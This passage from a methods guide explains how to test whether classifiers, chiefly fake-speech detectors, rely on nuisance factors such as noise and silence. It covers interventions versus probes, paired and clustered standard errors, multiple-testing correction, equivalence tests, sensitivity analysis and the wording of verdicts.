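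The coefficients for altered training data come from the light version of AASIST, while those for existing data come from AASIST with RawBoost. This difference in detectors can't fully explain the disagreement, because planted noise also changed the RawBoost version's error rates far more than planted non-speech did.

The word "non-speech" also refers to two factors. Sahidullah and colleagues altered what the pauses contain, but in the existing data they measured how much of each recording the pauses take up. A detector could easily rely on one and not the other.

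The units differ too. The coefficients from the existing data are per unit of ℓ, the nuisance classifier's log-likelihood ratio. A one-unit change is ordinary for noise but very large for non-speech, because the standard deviations of ℓ are 1.739 and 0.162 respectively (on the most likely reading of the published figures). Multiplying each coefficient by its standard deviation gives the change associated with a typical difference between recordings.

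| AASIST with RawBoost, existing data | Noise | Non-speech |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine speech, per unit of ℓ | −0.18 | 3.89 |
| Fakes, per unit of ℓ | −0.07 | −1.49 |
| Genuine speech, per standard deviation | −0.31 | 0.63 |
| Fakes, per standard deviation | −0.12 | −0.24 |

The coefficients for non-speech are more than 20 times as large as those for noise before the conversion, but only about twice as large after it. These coefficients are based on raw scores, on which the classes are about 8 to 9 points apart, whereas 0.598 and 0.089 refer to standardised scores, so the two sets of numbers can't be compared directly.

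A detector that had learned a shortcut should give higher scores to recordings whose noise or non-speech resembles that in genuine recordings, so the coefficients should be positive, but only one of the four is. Differences between synthesisers may be distorting the results for fakes, but as they stand the coefficients are weak evidence for a shortcut, even for non-speech.

The two comparisons still differ in what they measure and in the range of noise they cover, so both rankings could be correct. The experiment with altered training data measures susceptibility to noise that perfectly predicts the class and can be as strong as the speech itself. The existing recordings are fairly clean, so they contain little variation in noise for the detector to respond to.

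Rubio and colleagues trained other detectors with RawBoost and edited their test inputs. For the detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 alone, adding strong noise to the fakes raised the detection cost from 0.004 to about 0.02, while adding four seconds of silence raised it to 0.26, which agrees with the ranking from the existing data. For the detector also trained on ASVspoof 5, the ranking depended on which class they edited. Silence was worse than noise when they edited only the fakes, but when they edited both classes, noise raised the cost to about 0.30 and silence to only about 0.10. There may be no general answer to whether noise or silence matters more.

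### A probe that found the wrong direction

The same conflict can arise inside a model. A probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from another model's internal activations, is an observational tool. *Watching the Wrong Thing* (Gavin_Lee, 2026), an audit of two fake-speech detectors, compared probes with interventions on the activations. The property was the class, genuine or fake, not a nuisance factor.

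At one layer of AASIST, a probe predicted the class of new recordings with 98.8% accuracy. The probe's confidence changes fastest along the direction defined by its weights. Gavin_Lee shifted the activations of genuine recordings along this direction, toward "fake", and recorded the probability the detector then assigned to "genuine".

| Direction of the push | Probability of "genuine" |
|---|---|
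| Random | 0.999 |
| Probe's weights | 0.997 |
| From the mean of genuine recordings to the mean of fakes | 0.033 |

Intervening along the difference in means reversed the detector's classification, but an investigator who tested only the probe's direction would have concluded that the detector does not use this information.

A probe can recover the class exactly even when moving the activations along its direction doesn't change the detector's output. Suppose one activation is a = y + n and another is b = n, where y is the class and n is noise. The best probe computes a − b, which cancels the noise and leaves y. If the rest of the detector uses a + b, then raising a and lowering b by the same amount changes the probe's output but not the detector's. The class means differ only in a, so moving along the direction between them changes a alone, which does change the detector's output.

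The complete failure was not typical. Of six valid tests across the two detectors, the probe's direction had no effect in two and a weaker effect than the difference-in-means direction in three. In the sixth, neither direction changed the answer. Some of the results for the second detector come from a single training run. The audit is still a good reason not to treat a probe's ability to read a nuisance factor as evidence that the model relies on that factor.

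### Checks for reconciling the results

An investigator should first check that the results differ by more than chance. *UNMASK*, for instance, had only 27 pairs for testing the pattern that neither text model appeared to use. If the conflict is real, the checks below cover the most likely reasons, starting with those that need no new experiment.

1. Check that both results measure the same quantity: the same trained model, factor and outcome, in the same units. A change in score and a change in error rate can differ because of the threshold alone.
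2. Check that they cover the same population. The simplest way is to edit the very inputs that went into the observational comparison, as Muthukumar and colleagues did. Otherwise, reweight one set of inputs to match the other on recorded properties such as age and hair length.
3. Check that the factor varies over the same range. Repeat the edit at the strengths found in the existing data, and see whether the effect there is large enough to matter.
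4. Look for a faulty edit. A sham edit and a sample of inspected inputs can reveal unwanted changes such as the added beards. If people supply the true labels, check whether the edit changes their answers too.
5. Work out how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be. A property that lowers accuracy by 20 points, and is 55 points more common in one group, produces a gap of 11 points. That is roughly what remains between dark-skinned and light-skinned women after the larger of the two adjustments for hair length. If no plausible property is that unevenly distributed, confounding by a single property is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In other cases it may explain nearly everything, as Reber and colleagues suspect for the length bias of reward models.
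6. Look for opposite effects that cancel. Plot the change in score for each input, and calculate the average separately for each class and for any group in which the effect might reverse.

Once these checks have produced an explanation, the investigator can test it by using the effects from the experiment to predict the gap in the existing data. For the parliamentarians, this means multiplying each attribute's effect on accuracy by the difference in its frequency between the two groups, then adding the results, with extra terms for attributes that interact. If the total falls well short of the observed gap, the explanation is incomplete.

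## Statistical analysis and the wording of the verdict

An investigator who edits 200 recordings and scores both versions of each has 200 differences in score. To reach a verdict, the investigator needs to average the differences, calculate a margin of error that accounts for how the recordings were selected, and limit the claim to what the experiment tested.

### Standard errors for paired scores

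The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if someone repeated the study with new inputs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two language models on the same questions. It works equally well for one classifier and two versions of each input:

SE = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ·SE₁·SE₂)

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the mean original score and the mean edited score, and ρ is the correlation between the two scores of an input. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 for both the original and edited inputs. With 200 inputs, SE₁ and SE₂ are both 0.25/√200, or about 0.018. If ρ is 0.95, the standard error of the difference is 0.0056. For two separate groups of 200 inputs, ρ is zero and the standard error of the difference is 0.025.

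If the edit raises the average score by 0.02, the 95% confidence interval is 0.009 to 0.031 in the paired design and −0.029 to 0.069 with separate groups. The second interval includes zero, so only the paired design detects the effect. Separate groups would need 4,000 inputs each to match the paired design's precision.

### Repeated speakers, patients and templates

These formulas assume that the inputs are independent, but recordings of the same speaker usually aren't. Miller's clustered formula allows for this:

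SE = (1/n) · √(Σ (sum of d − d̄ within a speaker)²)

Here d is the difference for one recording, d̄ is the overall average, and the outer sum runs over speakers. When a speaker's deviations share a sign, they add up before they are squared, which makes the standard error larger. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

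Suppose the 200 inputs in the paired example are ten recordings from each of 20 speakers, and the differences have a correlation of 0.5 within each speaker. The standard error then rises from 0.0056 to 0.013, so the interval for an effect of 0.02 now includes zero.

Several edits of the same original also form a cluster. For the rare pattern that neither text model appeared to use, *UNMASK* accepted 55 edits from only 27 originals, so the test used 27 pairs. Counting all 55 as independent, with the same average and spread, would have lowered the p-value from 0.11 to about 0.02. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applies the same principle to questions asked in six paraphrases each, treating each question rather than each paraphrase as the independent unit.

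The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. If the verdict is meant to cover synthesisers outside the test, ten synthesisers count as ten observations, however many recordings each one produced.

### Testing many candidate factors

With 172 candidate patterns and three labels, *UNMASK* had 516 possible associations to test. If none of them were real, a 5% threshold would still flag about 26.

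*UNMASK* corrects for multiple testing with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05·k/m, and treats the first k as significant. This limits the expected share of false positives among the findings to 5%. The stricter Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which limits the chance of even one false positive.

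Ravuru and Srivastava describe no such correction for the ten later tests on edited texts, each run at the 1% level. Applied to the p-values from one BERT training run, Benjamini–Hochberg at 1% would keep all nine patterns that BERT relied on, while Bonferroni would keep six. The three that Bonferroni would drop are the ones that passed for BERT and failed for RoBERTa, so the difference between the two models depends on BERT's weakest results.

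Correction doesn't help an investigator who picks the factor with the largest effect and then reports that effect from the same data, because the largest effect is usually partly due to chance. Kaplan chose two traits for close study after a preliminary run, then wrote new questions for them. Checking the results repeatedly causes a similar problem. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated studies with no true effect in which the researcher looked at the data up to 100 times and stopped at the first p-value below 5%. Of these studies, 37.6% produced a false positive. An investigator who keeps generating edited inputs until the test becomes significant is making the same mistake.

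### One trained model or a training method

A verdict on a bank's detector is about one fixed program, and testing that program on more inputs makes the verdict more precise. A claim about a training method also has to account for differences between training runs, which more test inputs cannot reduce.

These differences can be large even when the models score almost the same on ordinary tests. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) compared 100 language classifiers, produced by training five versions of BERT 20 times each with different random starting values. Accuracy varied by less than 1% on the ordinary test sets, but much more on most of the tests designed to expose shortcuts. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), the runs differed only in the order of the training examples. For the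 two best-performing setups, one or two runs out of five did substantially worse than the rest on all three sets of unfamiliar images.

Suppose an edit changes the score by 0.08 on average across training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.04 between runs. With five runs, the 95% interval for the method is about 0.03 to 0.13, however many recordings the investigator edits. With two runs it is −0.28 to 0.44, which is too wide to show whether the edit raises or lowers the score.

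### Which change to measure

The same edit can look large or small depending on the outcome. The table below uses a decision threshold of 0.5.

| Probability before | Probability after | Change in probability | Change in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 2.54 | Unchanged |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.08 | Changed |
| 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 2.31 | Unchanged |

In the first row, the model relies heavily on the factor, yet no decision changes. That reliance could still cause harm on inputs that start just below the threshold. The last row shows why probabilities can mislead when a model is very confident. They have little room to move near 0 or 1, whereas log-odds have no upper limit. With log-odds, however, a few extreme inputs can dominate the average.

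Decisions also carry less information than scores. Miller calculates that if scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, rounding each one to yes or no triples their variance, from 1/12 to 1/4. It therefore makes sense to test for reliance with raw scores or log-odds, and to report how often decisions change at the threshold actually used to measure the consequences.

An error rate such as the EER is calculated over a whole test set, so there are no per-input differences to average. The investigator therefore uses a bootstrap. Each round draws speakers at random with replacement, calculates the EER before and after the edit on that same draw, and takes the difference. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the differences forms the interval.

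### Averages that hide reliance

The mean change in scores can be zero even when a classifier relies on the spurious feature. For example, an edit might raise half of the scores by 0.2 and lower the other half by 0.2. Tanaka and colleagues avoid this problem by defining reliance through squared changes. They compare each output with the average output for the same core features across the values of the spurious feature, then average the squared differences. If both versions of an input are equally common in deployment, each score in the example is 0.1 from its average, so the measure is 0.01 whether the scores rise or fall.

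Tanaka and colleagues prove that this measure equals the amount that reliance on the spurious feature adds to the model's mean squared error, provided that the feature carries no extra information about the target in deployment. Random disturbance from the editing also adds to the squared changes, so the investigator should calculate the same measure for a sham edit and compare the two.

Averaging over several outcomes can hide an effect in the same way. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across seven traits did not change, even though two of the traits did.

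### Showing that an effect is small

A non-significant result can mean there is no effect or that the test was too weak to find one. Removing the rare pattern in *UNMASK* lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, with a standard error of about 4.5 points. The 90% interval runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of 0.3, so the test can't rule out an effect about as large as the largest effect among the ten patterns.

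An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. The investigator first sets a margin, the smallest effect that would matter. The null hypothesis is that the true effect is at least that large, in either direction, and the data must refute both possibilities. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) traces the method to drug regulation, where the maker of a generic medicine must show that the body absorbs it in nearly the same way as the original. At the 5% level, the test establishes equivalence exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin.

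With a margin of 0.03, four results with 200 inputs per version would read as follows.

| Estimate | Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.080 | 0.0056 | 0.071 to 0.089 | An effect larger than the margin |
| 0.020 | 0.0056 | 0.011 to 0.029 | A real effect, smaller than the margin |
| 0.002 | 0.0056 | −0.007 to 0.011 | No effect as large as the margin |
| 0.020 | 0.025 | −0.021 to 0.061 | Inconclusive |

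The investigator has to fix the margin before seeing the results and should base it on consequences, such as the shift that would change an unacceptable number of decisions. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the smallest margin that would have passed, because with more than 11,000 paired trials even trivial effects would be statistically significant. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) also reports such margins, but describes them as bounds on the effects it can exclude, not as proof of equivalence. It treats the result as inconclusive if the bound is larger than any defensible margin. This is the safer reading, because any result would pass with a wide enough margin.

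Showing that two training methods are equivalent takes many runs. Knopov and Shvai re-examined a comparison that used two runs per method and failed to show equivalence within 0.01 AUC. They estimate that it had about a 3% chance of showing equivalence. An 80% chance would have required twelve runs per method, even if the methods were identical.

A model can still pass an equivalence test on the mean when large individual effects cancel out. If the output rises by 0.2 on half of 200 inputs and falls by 0.2 on the other half, the 90% interval for the mean change is −0.023 to 0.023, which is within a margin of 0.03. A negative verdict therefore also needs a limit on individual changes.

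### How strong a hidden difference would have to be

A confidence interval accounts for chance variation but not for confounding. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld et al., 2026) gives an example from tests of whether a model has memorised its training documents. If the developer includes documents at random, the difference in mean score between included and excluded documents estimates the effect of inclusion. If the two groups are instead articles from before and after the model's cutoff date, they also differ in topic and style, so the difference in mean score is confounded.

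When only the second kind of comparison is possible, a sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an unmeasured difference would have to be to explain the gap. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, developed a version for linear regression that needs only two numbers, the t-value of the coefficient (the estimate divided by its standard error) and the degrees of freedom (roughly the number of inputs minus the number of coefficients). With f = |t|/√df, the robustness value is

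RV = ½ · (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

A hidden property could reduce the coefficient to zero if it explained this share of the remaining variation in both the nuisance factor and the score, but not if it explained less of both.

Suppose a regression of scores on pen marks gives t = 4 with 1,000 degrees of freedom. The robustness value is 11.9%, and a confounder strength of 6.2% would be enough to bring the lower end of the 95% interval to zero. With the same t-value and 100,000 degrees of freedom, the robustness value is only 1.3%. The two results are equally significant, but a far weaker confounder could explain the second, which is a common situation with large test sets.

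The investigator can judge whether 11.9% is plausible by comparing it with a measured property, for example by asking whether anything unrecorded could matter as much as lesion size. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett, in *sensemakr*, describe software that calculates this comparison, and warn that using the measured property's own figures directly can greatly understate the bias.

The formula needs a correction when the factor is the same for a whole cluster, such as a scanner that a hospital uses for all its patients. Strezhnev (2026), in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*, points out that a hospital-level confounder can't explain differences between patients in the same hospital. The correction divides f by the square root of the share of leftover score variation that lies between clusters. In a study of sea-level rise and political attitudes, where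 that share was 32%, the correction raised the robustness value from 7.4% to 12.7%.

For text, the hidden difference is often some part of the wording that the analysis represents poorly. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) shows that a more detailed representation isn't always better. It omits less, but it can also predict almost perfectly which texts contain the attribute under study, leaving few comparable texts without it. The paper's robustness value is lower when either problem is worse.

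Error rates need a version based on ratios. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) uses the E-value, which for a risk ratio R is R + √(R(R − 1)). A ratio of 1.3 has an E-value of 1.92, so a confounder would have to be associated with both the exposure and the outcome by a factor of 1.92 to explain the ratio fully. If the two associations are a and b, the confounder can account for a ratio of at most ab/(a + b − 1).

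This formula gives another way to check whether hair length explains IBM's errors. The classifier mislabelled 17.5% of dark-skinned women and 1.5% of light-skinned women, a ratio of 11.7. Short hair was 1.57 times as common among the dark-skinned women (72% versus 46%). However strongly short hair affects errors, this imbalance can explain a ratio of at most 1.57, which leaves at least a sevenfold difference unexplained. A finer measure of hair length could explain more.

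### Four wordings and the evidence for each

Patra and Jha propose that a result supports a claim only if the claim, the study's design and the statistical method's guarantee fit together. The wordings below apply this to D, a fake-speech detector. The silence durations are the medians from ASVspoof 2019, and the other figures are invented.

If the evidence shows only a correlation in the data:

> Genuine recordings in this dataset begin with longer silences than fakes (medians of 0.77 and 0.05 seconds), so silence is a possible shortcut. Nobody has tested whether D relies on it.

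This requires:

- the distribution of the factor in each class
- confirmation in data that played no part in choosing the factor, with a correction for the number of candidates

If D's scores also differ between recordings with long and short silences, the report can add this, along with the causal graph behind the comparison and a robustness value. It should still avoid the words "relies" and "effect".

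If the evidence shows reliance:

> Lengthening the leading silence of 200 fakes from 0.05 to 0.77 seconds raised D's score by 0.08 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.09). Replacing the silence with a different silence of the same length changed the score by 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01). D relies on leading silence in fakes of this kind.

This requires:

- paired scores for every class that the claim covers, with standard errors that allow for clusters
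- a sham edit with a clearly smaller effect
- an inspected sample in which the label and the other properties survived the edit
- a change within the range that occurs naturally

If the evidence shows a shortcut:

> D relies on leading silence because of a correlation in its training data. The edit raised the score by an average of 0.08 in ten detectors trained as D was, and by 0.01 in ten trained on the same recordings with the silences made equal (difference 0.07, 95% interval 0.05 to 0.09). The correlation comes from how developers trim synthetic speech and may not hold elsewhere.

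This requires all the evidence for reliance, and also:

- the correlation in D's own training data
- retraining that removes the correlation and changes nothing else, with several runs on each side
- an argument that the correlation is accidental

Outsiders often can't retrain a commercial model, so for the skin-lesion network that reacted to surgical ink, the verdict has to stop at reliance.

If the evidence shows no reliance above a stated size:

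> Varying the leading silence between 0.05 and 0.77 seconds changed D's average score by less than the preset margin of 0.03, both for fakes (90% interval −0.001 to 0.005) and for genuine recordings (−0.004 to 0.002). None of the 200 recordings in either class had a score change of more than 0.10. The test detected no reliance on leading silence beyond these limits.

This requires:

- a margin fixed before the test, with the whole 90% interval inside it for each class
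- a limit on individual changes
- a positive control, such as a model known to rely on silence, whose scores the same edit does move

If the uncertainty interval includes zero and extends beyond the margin, the result is inconclusive, and the report should give the range of effects that remain possible.
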